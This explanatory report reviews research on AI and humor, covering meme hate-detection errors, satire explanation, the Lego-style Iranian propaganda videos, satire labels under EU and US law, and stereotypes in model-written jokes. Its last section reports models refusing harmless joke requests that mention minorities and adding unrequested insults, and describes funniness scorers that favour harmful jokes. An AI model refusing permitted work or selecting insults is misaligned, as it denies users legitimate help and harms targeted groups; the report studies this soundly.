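The models missed coded hate for the opposite reason, by taking friendly words at face value. One meme put the words "family trip in Mexico" on a picture of a distressed immigrant family with a border patrol agent. Claude 3 Haiku described it as a family's trip to Mexico. Qwen2 noticed the border agent and called the phrase humorous or ironic, but it didn't work out whom the irony mocked and found nothing offensive.

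Examples in the prompt did not always help. LLaVA flagged a meme joking about the Holocaust when the prompt contained only instructions. When the prompt also included three labeled memes, none of which resembled this one, the model described the Nazi soldiers in the picture as people "from a past era" and called the meme harmless.

Chowdhury and colleagues do not count how often each type of error occurred, but their overall scores show how much the prompt can matter. With a short prompt, GPT-4o mini caught 51% of hateful memes and correctly allowed 77% of harmless ones. Selvanayagam and Kurti used a longer prompt and found the reverse pattern, with the same model catching 113 of 125 hateful memes but flagging 104 harmless ones. Their exact counts are unreliable, because they add up to 487 memes although the researchers say they left out the refusals. Still, anyone who calls a model too strict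 or too lenient should say which prompt it received.

### Arabic memes

Most tests of meme detection use English. For *AHA-MEMES*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 Arabic memes from Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and Twitter, and three trained native speakers labeled them. They labeled a meme hateful only if it attacked people for a protected characteristic, such as religion or sex, so other rude jokes counted as harmless. Most of the 3,150 harmless memes were humorous or sarcastic, so the collection also shows how often models flag legitimate jokes.

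The test set has 1,000 memes, of which 337 are hateful. The researchers report accuracy and recall, from which one can calculate the two kinds of error:

| Model | Hateful memes missed (of 337) | Harmless memes flagged (of 663) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, not fine-tuned | 242 | 17 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, not fine-tuned | 183 | 43 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 116 | 87 | 0.77 |

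GPT-5 caught only 28% of hateful memes and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 46%. Both were much better at leaving harmless memes alone. The fine-tuned model is far smaller and had the best macro-F1, but it flagged twice as many harmless memes as Gemini and five times as many as GPT-5. A platform that mainly wants to protect legitimate humor might reasonably prefer GPT-5 or Gemini despite their lower macro-F1.

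The researchers read Gemini's explanations and found that it missed hateful memes because it interpreted implicit attacks on women or religious groups as harmless humor or satire, even though it recognized the meme formats and read the Arabic dialects correctly. Its false alarms were mostly offensive jokes in dialect that the annotators did not consider hateful.

The real miss rates may be higher. To find enough hateful memes, the researchers preselected likely candidates with another model, Gemma 3, so the collection may contain too few of the subtle attacks that models tend to overlook.

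Without fine-tuning or step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B scored a macro-F1 of 0.64 on the Arabic memes and 0.63 on Hateful Memes, which is in English. These scores don't establish that models do worse in Arabic, but they may still do so, because researchers designed the English test to be difficult. A fair comparison would need memes of similar difficulty in both languages.

Culture also affects what counts as a correct answer. Kmainasi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher in which annotators from five countries agreed on only 74% of meme labels, and American and Indian annotators agreed on 67%. A model that matched the American annotators perfectly would disagree with the Indian ones on about a third of memes.

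### Sarcasm and satirical news

Recognizing sarcasm is easier to test than recognizing hate, because the question is only whether the literal words are meant seriously. MemeCF includes 3,588 memes for this task. On the 538 in the test set, Sharma and Patil's classifier was 79.2% accurate. Phi-4 Multimodal, the best of four small general-purpose models not trained on the task, was 66.9% accurate, while a program that called every meme sarcastic would score 55%. Since GPT-5.5 wrote the labels, the test partly measures agreement with GPT-5.5. Even an accurate sarcasm detector could not determine whether a meme is acceptable, because both a bigot and a critic of bigotry can be sarcastic.

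In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) gave models the harder task of explaining what each of 1,000 articles was satirizing and how. Half the articles came from The Onion and half from The Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical website. The models could search the web for news that the jokes relied on.

Some prompts borrowed the idea of the unreliable narrator from literary criticism. In a satirical article, the narrator reports something absurd with a straight face, while the author expects readers to see through it. The prompt therefore asked for four things, which were the type of narrator, what the narrator claims, what the author really thinks, and how the gap between the two creates the satire. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the explanations from 1 to 5. These are the averages for Betoota articles:

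| Model | Ordinary prompt | Unreliable-narrator prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.31 | 3.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.83 | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.91 | 5.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.98 | 5.00 |

The special prompt clearly helped the small models, but the frontier models, which were tested on only 100 of the articles, had almost no room to improve. The literary theory behind the prompt may not explain the improvement. A prompt with the same four steps but no mention of narrators produced larger gains in seven of eight comparisons, so the small models seem to have benefited mainly from having the task broken into parts.

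Naming the real event or person behind an article was harder. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 4.5 out of 5, and the small models averaged about 2. The small models often repeated invented characters and events as if they were real.

The small models also identified the type of narrator more accurately in The Onion than in Betoota. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was right for 74% of the American articles and 46% of the Australian ones. The models may be more familiar with American satire, but with only one publication from each country, the gap could equally come from style or subject matter. These scores are also uncertain because three human raters agreed poorly on narrator type.

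The main limitation for moderation is that every article was satire, and the prompts asked the models to explain it as satire. The near-perfect scores don't show that GPT-5.6 can tell satire from sincere news, let alone from propaganda presented as satire. Gupta and colleagues note that earlier text classifiers trained to distinguish satire from fake news learned stylistic shortcuts. A propagandist could defeat such a classifier by copying The Onion's deadpan style.

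### Does explaining a joke help a model judge it?

Whether a model judges a meme better after explaining it depends on how the model was trained, though many researchers have assumed that explaining first helps. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, in two ways. It was 67.0% accurate on Hateful Memes when trained to write an explanation and then a label, compared with 72.2% when trained to give only the label. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) also found in *ExPO-HM* that earlier methods of explaining first did worse than plain fine-tuning.

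Xu and colleagues blame interference between labeling a meme and explaining the label. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for predicting every word of the target text, and the label is a single word after a long explanation, so most of the training goes into the wording of explanations. They therefore trained the model in stages, first on background knowledge about the training memes, drawn partly from Wikipedia, then on labels, and finally on the memes it had labeled with the least confidence. Accuracy on Hateful Memes rose to 80.2%, but on two other collections the method beat training on labels alone by less than two points.

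With suitable training, a model can explain its decisions without becoming less accurate. A human reviewer can then check whether the model identified the right detail. But there is little evidence that explanations improve the decisions. The reinforcement learning system, which explains its answers, is about as accurate as the two-stage system, which only labels memes.

Asking a model without task-specific training to reason first improves detection modestly. Across nine models, Kmainasi and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning raised the average macro-F1 on the Hateful Memes benchmark by 0.02, mainly because the models missed fewer hateful memes.

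A model that reasons over a platform's written policy might do better, since the policy would define what is and isn't allowed. The HarMeme test is a rough trial of this idea, because the frontier models were given a definition of harm. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, still scored nine points below the trained classifier. But it produced only about 34 tokens (words or word fragments) per meme, which leaves little room for reasoning. The definition was also a single vague sentence, so a detailed policy with examples and exceptions could help considerably more. Chance and Chang's experiment is a reason for caution, because definitions of reclaimed slurs changed older models' explanations more than their decisions.

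A model could correctly explain how the Eastbank joke works and still fail to classify it as hateful or not, because the explanation may not show whether the author believes the accusation or is mocking people who do.

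## Can platforms act on the source or require a label instead of judging the joke?

A platform that can't tell whether a joke is sincere could instead check who is behind the post, and act if a government secretly paid for it. Or it could leave the post up and require a label saying that it is satire or that AI made it. Neither option would require anyone to work out what the person who wrote the Eastbank joke really thinks of Eastbankers.

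Rules about the source can catch propagandists who hide their sponsor. They don't apply when a government jokes under its own name, and they lose much of their effect once ordinary users share copies. Labels can stop people from taking satire literally, but they do little about a message that viewers already know is a joke.

### The Lego-style videos of Explosive Media

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. During the war that followed, millions of people watched AI-generated cartoons in which toy figures in the style of *The Lego Movie* acted out an American defeat. In one, President Donald Trump falls through a whirlwind of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein while a rapper taunts him. The makers called themselves Explosive Media and said they were independent.

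According to RRM Canada's *Explosive Media* (2026), an analysis by a unit of the Canadian foreign ministry, the group opened accounts on Telegram and Instagram on June 25, 2025. It posted one-minute videos in Farsi in which human hosts discussed that month's war between Israel and Iran. Few people watched. On March 7, 2026, the group switched to English-language Lego-style satire, and its view counts rose quickly. The unit estimates that at least 83 million people saw the videos that month, but thinks the true number was probably 200 million because platforms frequently removed the videos.

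These numbers are rough. The analysis uses "users" and "views" interchangeably, though 83 million views could come from far fewer people. It also gives no method for calculating the higher figure.

Factors other than the jokes could also explain the group's rise, which the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab partly credited to humor. The group changed its language and format at the same time, a week after the start of a war that dominated the news. It then opened accounts on TikTok and several other platforms, and the BBC, CNN and *The New York Times* covered it. A serious English-language cartoon about the war might also have done much better than a man talking in Farsi. 404 Media (2026) points to the format, since people almost everywhere recognize Lego, whereas the White House's video game memes about the war make sense mainly to people who know the games. That would explain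 why the videos spread across countries even if nobody found them funny.

### Who was behind the videos?

RRM Canada says it has directly linked the operation to the Iranian state, but its evidence is circumstantial. A man who hosted more than twenty of the group's Farsi videos strongly resembles someone Instagram listed as a collaborator on a Lego-style video. The collaborator worked on the 2024 presidential campaign of Saeed Jalili, who represents Iran's Supreme Leader on the Supreme National Security Council. A Telegram account of Jalili's later directed followers to the man at Explosive Media.

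The analysis dates that recommendation to June 2025, but its endnote cites posts from December 2024 and January 2025, months before the date it gives for the group's launch. At least one of these dates is probably wrong. Even if every connection is correct, the evidence links the group to a politician's campaign worker but doesn't show who paid for the videos or decided their content.

Better evidence came from the group's spokesman, who calls himself Mr Explosive. In a BBC interview republished by MyJoyOnline, he first denied working for the Iranian government, then admitted that it was a "customer." He had already told the BBC in Instagram messages that Iranian officials had commissioned several projects. He also said the government had given him "journalist internet" at a time when most Iranians had no access. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS said that anyone with the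 bandwidth to make and upload these videos was cooperating with the regime, officially or unofficially (McNeil, 2026, *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos*).

The group still denies state control. According to Gooya News' *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026), Mr Explosive told the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN on November 30 that the group was independent and earned money by selling and licensing its music. He also claimed that a member of the US military donated part of his monthly pay. A studio can write its own jokes and still sell some of them to the state, so having a government customer doesn't rule out some independence. But a viewer who heard only the group's claim in earlier interviews that it was "totally independent" would have been misled about who was paying.

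The look of a video doesn't reveal who made it. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that on March 10 the Tasnim News Agency, affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, shared a Lego-style video whose watermark apparently named a state-run institute. In July, NEWSru.co.il's *Автором иранских пропагандистских видео в стиле LEGO оказался медбрат из США* (2026) relayed a *New York Post* report that a nurse in Milwaukee had made viral Lego-style videos glorifying Iran. If he was working alone, a platform that treated every such video as Iranian state propaganda would have mistaken an American's opinions for a foreign government's.

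### Why YouTube removed the channel

YouTube suspended Explosive Media's channel on March 27, according to The Star's *YouTube suspends pro-Iran channel posting Lego-style clips mocking Trump* (2026). On April 9, the group wrote on X that YouTube had taken the channel down "again" for "violent content," and asked whether Lego-style animations were really violent. YouTube instead cited violations of its policies on spam, deceptive practices and scams, without elaborating. These policies cover anything from misleading thumbnails and comment spam to financial fraud, according to The National (2026).

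The reason matters because a rule on violence would have required YouTube to judge the cartoons and decide whether a toy missile hitting a toy city counts as violence. A rule on deception could rest on how the channel behaved, including whether it hid a sponsor. But YouTube never said it had found a hidden sponsor, so outsiders can't tell whether it correctly removed a covert state channel or wrongly removed political satire. That makes the case weak evidence about source-based enforcement.

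The removal had little effect. The Star reported that other people kept sharing the videos on YouTube itself. Instagram blocked the group's account for several hours and then restored it, and its accounts on X, TikTok and Telegram stayed open. The BBC found that new accounts appeared as quickly as old ones were closed.

According to RRM Canada, accounts located in Russia or Iran generated only 4.38% of the views in March, so blocking all of them would have left more than 95% of the views. Location is a poor guide to who controls an account, though, and some Iranian accounts may have looked foreign because Iranians need a VPN, which can disguise a user's location, to reach X. State media seem to have mattered mostly at the start, when accounts including the Russian broadcaster RT promoted the first Lego-style video within 12 hours of its release. To stop a campaign at its source, a platform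 may therefore have to act in the first day or two, when it knows least about who is behind it.

Esmaeil Baghaei, a spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry, called the channel independent and accused YouTube of shutting it down to suppress the truth about an illegal war, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran criticises YouTube ban on LEGO-style war satire channel* (2026). The complaint was hypocritical, since his government had cut off 99% of the country from the internet. But people with no sympathy for the Iranian government could still reasonably wonder why an American company had removed a channel that mocked the American president during a war, under a rule the company would not explain. YouTube could have answered by naming the conduct it objected to, so that people could check whether it treated pro-American channels the same way.

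### The case for acting on concealed sponsorship

People judge a message partly by who is behind it. Someone who thinks a few young Iranians made a cartoon about the war in their spare time may trust it more than someone who knows the Iranian government is a customer. A rule against hiding a sponsor gives viewers that information without making a reviewer decide whether the cartoon is funny, fair or sincere. An independent cartoonist could post the same video without breaking the rule.

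Disclosure is most useful when a joke makes factual claims. One Explosive Media video showed Iranian forces capturing the pilot of a downed American jet, although US officials said special forces had rescued the airman. Mr Explosive told the BBC that there may have been no rescue and that the Americans had come to steal uranium. An American TikTok commentator then told her viewers that the group's Lego videos had been "shockingly accurate so far" and had broken the uranium story. Her viewers might have been more careful if the videos had carried a notice about the group's customer.

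Platforms can also act on how accounts behave, without knowing who owns them or interpreting their jokes. ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) describes two networks of roughly 20 accounts each on X, whose posts drew more than a billion views in the first month of the war. Analysts at ISD, a research organization that studies extremism and disinformation, identified the networks from account records and from patterns in what the accounts shared and reposted. In one network, 82% of reposts promoted other accounts in that network, and in the other, 91% did. One account had changed its name 69 times.

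Several of the accounts called themselves parodies, with names such as "Kim Jong Un Parody." ISD thinks this was probably a way around X's ban on impersonation. A reviewer who looked only at the names might have treated the accounts as harmless fun, but their reposting patterns revealed the network. X removed many of the accounts, though it was unclear whether the company knew they belonged to networks.

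It is easier to show that accounts work together than to show whom they work for. Apart from reposts by diplomats and people in state media, ISD found no evidence that a government backed either network, and it could not tell whether the operators wanted money or influence. RRM Canada nonetheless cites the same ISD article for an estimate that "Iran's broader AI-driven operations" gained over a billion views. A platform that relied on the Canadian summary could easily treat accounts of unknown ownership as Iranian state operations.

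False accusations could be common because most satirists have no secret sponsor. Suppose a platform investigates 1,000 satirical channels, of which 20 secretly work for a government. If it identifies 80% of those 20 and wrongly accuses 3% of the others, it will catch 16 covert channels and accuse about 29 independent ones. If it removed every channel it accused, most of those removed would be independent. The platform could reduce this harm by first asking a suspected channel to disclose any sponsors, and removing it only if it refuses or there is good evidence that it lied.

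A source rule also can't replace rules about content. One Explosive Media video showed Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu drinking blood, which recalls a centuries-old accusation against Jews. Mr Explosive said the group's videos were anti-Zionist, not antisemitic. Who paid for the video has no bearing on whether he is right, and a label naming the sponsor would not make the image less hateful.

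### Jokes posted under a government's own name

In January 2026, the White House posted an altered photograph that showed Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney, crying after her arrest. According to Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026), the US homeland security secretary's account had already posted the original, in which she was not crying. When critics objected, a White House communications official replied that the "memes will continue."

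David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, said that calling the picture a meme seemed like an attempt to pass it off as a joke, presumably to shield the White House from criticism. The administration had often posted cartoonish AI images, but this one was realistic. Viewers might have recognized an exaggerated flood of tears as mockery of her, but ordinary tears made the picture look like a record of what had happened.

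Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praised the White House's social media work, said people who live online would instantly recognize the picture as a meme. He said their grandparents might not, but would ask their families about it because it looked real, which leaves out grandparents who will not ask.

A rule against hidden sponsors would not cover this picture, because the White House posted it from its official account. A platform could ban all governments from posting memes, but that would also block harmless jokes. To address the picture itself, the platform needs a rule about realistic alterations, which could apply to any account.

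Iran's embassies have also joked openly. *Iran's diplomats launch a meme war*, by the ISD researchers Sikora and Bodnar (2026), compares the activity of about 150 official Iranian accounts on X in the 50 days before the war and the first 50 days of it. Many of the accounts switched from diplomatic language to sarcasm and AI-generated memes. When Trump set an 8 p.m. deadline for Iran, the embassy in Zimbabwe asked whether he could move it to between 1 and 2. The accounts' total views rose from 55 million to 896 million between the two periods.

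Part of that increase came from posting more. The accounts published about 10,500 posts in the first period and 40,000 in the second, but views per post also rose roughly fourfold, from about 5,200 to 22,400. Sikora and Bodnar argue that the war alone can't explain the gains, but they did not compare joking posts with serious ones from the same weeks. They also suggest that the jokes improved Iran's image, but their only evidence is engagement figures. Their data do show that a government can attract a huge audience for jokes posted under its own name. Forcing Explosive Media to name its customer might therefore have made viewers more skeptical without making the videos much less popular.

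A joke's source can also change when somebody shares it. A German content creator made an AI video of Trump singing "Blockade, blockade" to the tune of the 1980s hit "Voyage, voyage." Iran's embassy in South Africa posted it and got 8.8 million views. The embassy's post used the creator's independent satire as government messaging. If a platform blocked every copy because a government had used the video, it would punish the creator for the embassy's choice.

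### Do labels change what people believe?

Labels that identify satire can prevent some misunderstandings. In *Flagging Facebook Falsehoods*, Garrett and Poulsen (2019) tested three kinds of warning on inaccurate political posts: that fact-checkers disputed the post, that other users disputed it, or that its publisher described itself as a source of humor. In an experiment with 218 people, the humor label reduced belief in the posts and willingness to share them, especially among people inclined to believe them. Garrett and Poulsen found no evidence that the other warnings helped. A second experiment, with 610 people, reproduced the results.

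Garrett suspected that the humor label worked because it explained to people why the claim was false. A bare warning that a claim is false leaves them to wonder why anyone would have made it up. Participants also resented the humor label less than the alternatives, perhaps because it didn't pit the publisher against a critic.

The result supports labeling websites such as The Onion, whose writers want readers to get the joke. It doesn't transfer easily to ironic propaganda, because Garrett and Poulsen tested whether people believed false claims. On the Eastbank forum, a humor label would help a newcomer who thinks somebody really wants to build a wall, but not a resident who already knows the wall is a joke and laughs because he thinks Eastbankers are thieves. The label might even help the author, who could point to it if accused of prejudice. If platforms let people choose the label themselves,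 extremists will too, as the supposed parody accounts on X did.

A platform can label an image as AI-made without judging the joke. For *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed misleading AI-generated images to 7,579 Americans in two experiments. Every label they tested reduced belief in the claims. But labels that mentioned only the use of AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post, so such labels might not slow a popular meme much.

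AI labels can also make people doubt things that are true. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi found that the label lowered belief in true and false headlines alike, by about a third as much as a label calling them false. A satirist who uses AI to illustrate a true accusation against a minister could therefore lose some credibility by labeling the illustration.

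None of these experiments tested people's reactions to cartoons like Explosive Media's. Telling viewers that AI made a video of toy soldiers would add little, since few would mistake it for real footage. They would learn more from a notice about the sponsor or a correction of the false claim about the pilot.

### The European rule for satirical deepfakes

The European Union now requires some of these labels. Article 50 of its AI Act, which covers disclosure of AI-generated content, took effect on August 2, 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026). In guidelines published less than two weeks earlier, the European Commission (2026) explained how the rules apply to satire.

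The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make one must disclose this in a way people can see or hear without special tools. Breaking Article 50 can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Reed Smith.

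The duty is lighter if the deepfake belongs to an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. The maker must still disclose the use of AI, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A comedy program might, for example, put the notice in its opening titles instead of across a politician's face. Under the guidelines, whether a work is evidently satirical depends on its style, where it appears and what its audience expects. If the audience could be unsure, the ordinary labeling rule applies.

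Someone therefore still has to judge the joke, but a mistake does less harm than it does when a platform removes posts. If an authority wrongly decides that a piece isn't evidently satirical, the maker needs a more prominent label, but the piece can stay up. The rule is hardest on deadpan satirists, who depend on the audience being briefly unsure. But it hurts them less than having to announce the joke would, because a "made with AI" label doesn't reveal whether the author is serious.

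Applied to the examples in this table, the guidelines would probably give these results if the maker were using AI professionally in the EU:

| Content | Could viewers take it for real? | Probable duty |
|---|---|---|
| Toy-style Trump falling through the Epstein files | No | No deepfake label |
| Realistic politician in a scene that plainly mocks a policy | Perhaps briefly | Lighter disclosure |
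| Realistic photograph of an arrested lawyer, with tears added | Yes | Ordinary label |

The Lego-style videos probably wouldn't need a deepfake label, because the guidelines exclude plainly unrealistic scenes and list a cartoon version of a historical image as an example of what isn't a deepfake. The videos would often carry a hidden mark anyway, since Article 50 separately requires companies that provide AI generators to make their output detectable by machines. But that mark concerns how the content was made. Under the guidelines, providers should not process information about the content's creator when marking it, so the mark can't expose a hidden sponsor.

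The law has applied for only four months, too short a time to judge whether it reduces deception or burdens satirists. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, argues that the law addresses a threat that never really materialized and that the burden will fall mainly on people who use AI properly. The second claim is plausible for satire, because a comedy studio in Paris has much more reason to fear a European fine than a propagandist in Tehran does. But the White House picture gives reason to doubt the first.

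### American courts and election deepfakes

American governments have much less freedom to require labels, because the First Amendment protects political speech, including satire. The leading case, *Kohls v. Bonta*, began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement that used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to call her the ultimate diversity hire. California's governor said this kind of voice manipulation should be illegal. In September he signed two laws on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued.

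One law, AB 2839, restricted materially deceptive content about elections. It allowed satire and parody, but only with a label saying the content was manipulated. In a video, the label's text had to be at least as large as the largest other text. On Kohls's video, a label of that size would have filled the screen.

Federal judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024. He accepted that deepfakes could harm elections, but found that the law restricted far too much protected speech and that California could have used less restrictive remedies, such as letting people answer false content with true information. In August 2025, he struck down both the law and its companion, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes. The AB 2655 ruling rested on Section 230, a federal statute that generally protects platforms from liability for what their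 users post.

Part of California's mistake was that AB 2839 exempted satire only if it carried a label that could destroy the satire, whereas the European rule requires the maker to avoid this. A requirement for a smaller label might have survived in court more easily, but AB 2839 had other problems, and the ruling doesn't guarantee that American courts would accept the European version.

A law may also avoid covering satire by defining deepfakes more narrowly. Kohls also challenged a Minnesota law on election deepfakes, but in January 2025 a federal judge denied his request to block it. One reason was that the law covered only content realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe, which did not include his labeled parodies. This protects satirists who label their work, but those who don't still have to guess whether a court would decide that a reasonable person would believe it.

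In September 2026, a federal judge found that a Montana law requiring disclaimers on negative political advertisements containing AI-generated content was likely unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). The case involved a political action committee accused of breaking the law, according to Hansen, in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. The court was concerned about viewpoint discrimination, meaning that the law treated speech differently depending on the opinion expressed, writes Manney (2026), in *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*, a commentary on a conservative website. A rule limited to negative content is especially hard on satire, since it requires a disclaimer on an AI image that ridicules a candidate but not on one that flatters the same candidate.

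Other states have taken different approaches. Shapanka noted in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there were no federal rules on AI in elections and that no consensus had emerged among the states. The First Amendment limits what governments can demand, but platforms are private companies and can require labels in their own rules, so in the United States the decision largely rests with them.

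### How labels get lost

A label protects only the people who see it. Kohls put "parody" in the title of his Harris video, but Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared the video with his followers without mentioning that it was a parody. A new post normally has a new caption, so its viewers don't see a warning that was in the old one.

Suppose a satirist makes a realistic AI video in which the mayor of the river town announces a wall around Eastbank. There are several places to put a notice, and each can fail when other people copy the video:

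| Where the notice is | How a copy can lose it |
|---|---|
| In the text of the post | Someone downloads the video and writes a new caption. |
| On the screen for the first three seconds | Someone cuts the opening to make the video shorter. |
| In the file's metadata, which is stored information about the file | Someone records the screen, which creates a new file. |
| In an invisible watermark spread through the picture | The mark may survive, but viewers learn nothing unless the platform looks for it and displays the result. |

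A notice that covers the picture for the whole video would be hardest to remove but also most likely to ruin the joke. Other kinds can be lost without any intent to deceive. Somebody who finds the mayor video hilarious may trim it for a group chat and cut off the notice, and a cousin from another town may then take the video seriously.

European law leaves much of this gap open. The Commission's guidelines ask makers to consider the audience they can reasonably foresee, including children and older people, who may be easier to mislead. Makers are not asked to consider everyone who might see a copy that others share. The guidelines also encourage, but do not require, platforms to preserve the machine-readable marks. Separate EU rules for the largest platforms list prominent markings on deceptive images and videos as one possible way to reduce risks to society.

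Platforms also apply their labels unevenly. ISD found that one AI-generated video of an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv carried an AI label on X and still received more than 11 million views. Other fabricated scenes from the same network, including depictions of captured American soldiers, had no label.

Labeling only some content can backfire. Quartz described research on an "implied truth" effect, in which warnings on some false stories made people more likely to believe false stories without warnings. The researchers cautioned that warnings could increase misperceptions overall. In their study, marking reliable stories as verified eliminated the implied truth effect. If satire labels have a similar effect, people used to seeing labels on jokes may be more easily fooled by a copy that has lost its label.

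## What do language models produce when they are asked to be funny?

Researchers have found that language models asked to write jokes can add unrequested insults or refuse harmless requests because they mention a minority. In one large experiment, more than half of the punchlines relied on stereotypes, although the researchers had chosen setups that made this likely. In another, most models refused far more often when a privileged speaker joked about a disadvantaged group than when the roles were reversed.

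The main models in both experiments date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not apply to newer ones. The tests of 2026 models described earlier had them classify or explain humor rather than write it.

### Stereotypes in the punchline

In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) had six open models complete jokes from Reddit. They selected jokes that a classifier had flagged as stereotypical, removed the punchlines, and kept 10,000 setups that the classifier rated neutral on their own. Each model wrote five new punchlines for every setup. One punchline was a pun on "bar," meaning both a standard and a pub counter, that relied on the stereotype of the drunken Irishman.

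The researchers then repeated the requests with a persona, instructing the model to speak exactly like one of 50 famous comedians, such as Joan Rivers or Bob Newhart. A specialized classifier and a general-purpose language model each rated the results. These are the averages for the six models:

| Rating | Ordinary request | Comedian persona |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical, according to the classifier | 54.9% | 59.1% |
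| Stereotypical, according to the language model | 57.8% | 58.7% |
| Toxic, according to the classifier | 70.9% | 75.8% |
| Toxic, according to the language model | 34.6% | 39.3% |

Comedian personas made the jokes somewhat more offensive on average, but the effect varied by model. In the language model's ratings, the share of toxic jokes rose from 28% to 41% for Mistral Small and hardly changed for Llama 3.1. The share of stereotypical jokes fell for one model, OLMo-2 13B. The averages combine gentle comedians with abrasive ones, so they don't show whether imitating Bob Newhart, for example, made a model's jokes any more offensive.

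The table doesn't show how often an ordinary request for a joke produces a stereotype. Every setup came from a joke with a stereotypical punchline, so the setups may have led the models toward one even though their wording was neutral. The original jokes were also already public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

Asking for an inoffensive joke lowered the stereotypical share from 61% to 52% for OLMo-2 13B and from 61% to 44% for an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. The toxic share fell by two percentage points or less for both. Dogra and colleagues conclude that harmful humor is partly built into what the models have learned about jokes. The choice of setups could also explain some of the result.

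The incongruity theory implies that a punchline should be surprising, but a stereotype is familiar almost by definition, so the researchers also checked how predictable stereotypical punchlines were to the models. For each token in a punchline, they took the negative logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to it, which is higher for less likely tokens. Among the three OLMo models, the average fell from 2.83 for punchlines without stereotypes to 2.76 for strongly stereotypical ones, so the stereotypical ones were slightly more predictable. Among the other three models, it rose from 2.65 to 2.75. The differences are small and point in opposite directions, so they don't support a general claim that stereotypes appear in the models' jokes because they are surprising or because they are predictable.

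### Why choosing the funniest joke can select for harm

Software that writes jokes can generate several candidates, score each for funniness and keep the best. If insults tend to score higher, it will select them even though nobody asked for one.

Suppose a comedy app has a model write five punchlines about Eastbank, and each has a 20% chance of insulting the people who live there. The share of users who receive an insult depends on the scorer:

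| How the scorer treats insults | Share of chosen jokes that are insulting |
|---|---|
| It ignores them | 20% |
| It is twice as likely to choose any given insult as any given harmless joke | About 30% |
| It always chooses an insult if there is one | 67% |

The last figure is 1 − 0.8⁵, the chance that at least one of the five punchlines is insulting. With 20 candidates, that chance rises to 99%. The same model writes the jokes in every case. If developers also trained the model on these scores, it would learn to write more insults.

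Dogra and colleagues found that scorers tend to favor harmful jokes. They trained one scorer to predict how many upvotes a joke would get on Reddit, then used it to pick the best of each model's five punchlines. In their summary, they report that stereotypical or toxic jokes scored 10% to 21% higher for humor. Those figures seem to describe the models with the largest differences, because the averages across all six models rose by at most 7% for stereotypes and about 6% for toxicity. The researchers do not report how often the winning punchline was stereotypical compared with the four it beat. Their results therefore support the idea that picking the highest-scoring joke adds harm, but don't measure how much.

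A language model that rated each joke "not funny", "amusing" or "hilarious" showed a similar tendency. It rated 81% of strongly stereotypical jokes hilarious, compared with 69% of those without stereotypes. But it gave more than two thirds of all jokes this top rating, so its ratings don't distinguish well between jokes, and they correlated only weakly with stereotypes (0.10) and toxicity (0.21).

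The scorers may partly reflect what people find funny. To check this, the researchers used an older collection in which people had judged satirical headlines written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model. Among GPT-4's headlines, 8 of the 39 that people found funny were stereotypical (21%), compared with 5 of the 55 unfunny ones (9%). The other two models' headlines showed smaller differences in the same direction. GPT-4's numbers are so small that a few different judgments could have removed the gap.

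### How reliable are the toxicity ratings?

The classifier labeled 71% of the ordinary jokes toxic and the language model labeled 35% toxic, so they disagreed on at least 36% of the jokes, and possibly many more. Dogra and colleagues did not have people rate the jokes for toxicity, so it is unclear which was closer to human judgment.

The satirical headlines, each paired with a serious one in their collection, give another reason for doubt. Llama-3.3-70B, the language model that rated them, classified between 82% and 83% of the serious headlines as toxic. Grim subjects such as crime or war may explain this, but a rating that labels four out of five serious headlines toxic is a poor measure of whether a joke insults anyone. Turning the headlines into satire raised the toxic share for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and lowered it for the Mistral model.

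Comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the percentages themselves, as long as a rater makes the same kinds of mistakes in each condition. Both raters found more toxicity with personas, which is some evidence that the increase is real. But many classifiers treat swearing as a sign of hate. If these raters did too, they would rate an imitation of Richard Pryor as more toxic than an ordinary joke even if it insulted nobody.

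Dogra and colleagues recommend that developers score jokes for harm as well as humor. That should lead to fewer insults being selected, but only if the harm scores are reasonably accurate. An app that discarded every joke the classifier labeled toxic would lose seven in ten, probably including many harmless ones.

### Refusals that depend on who is joking

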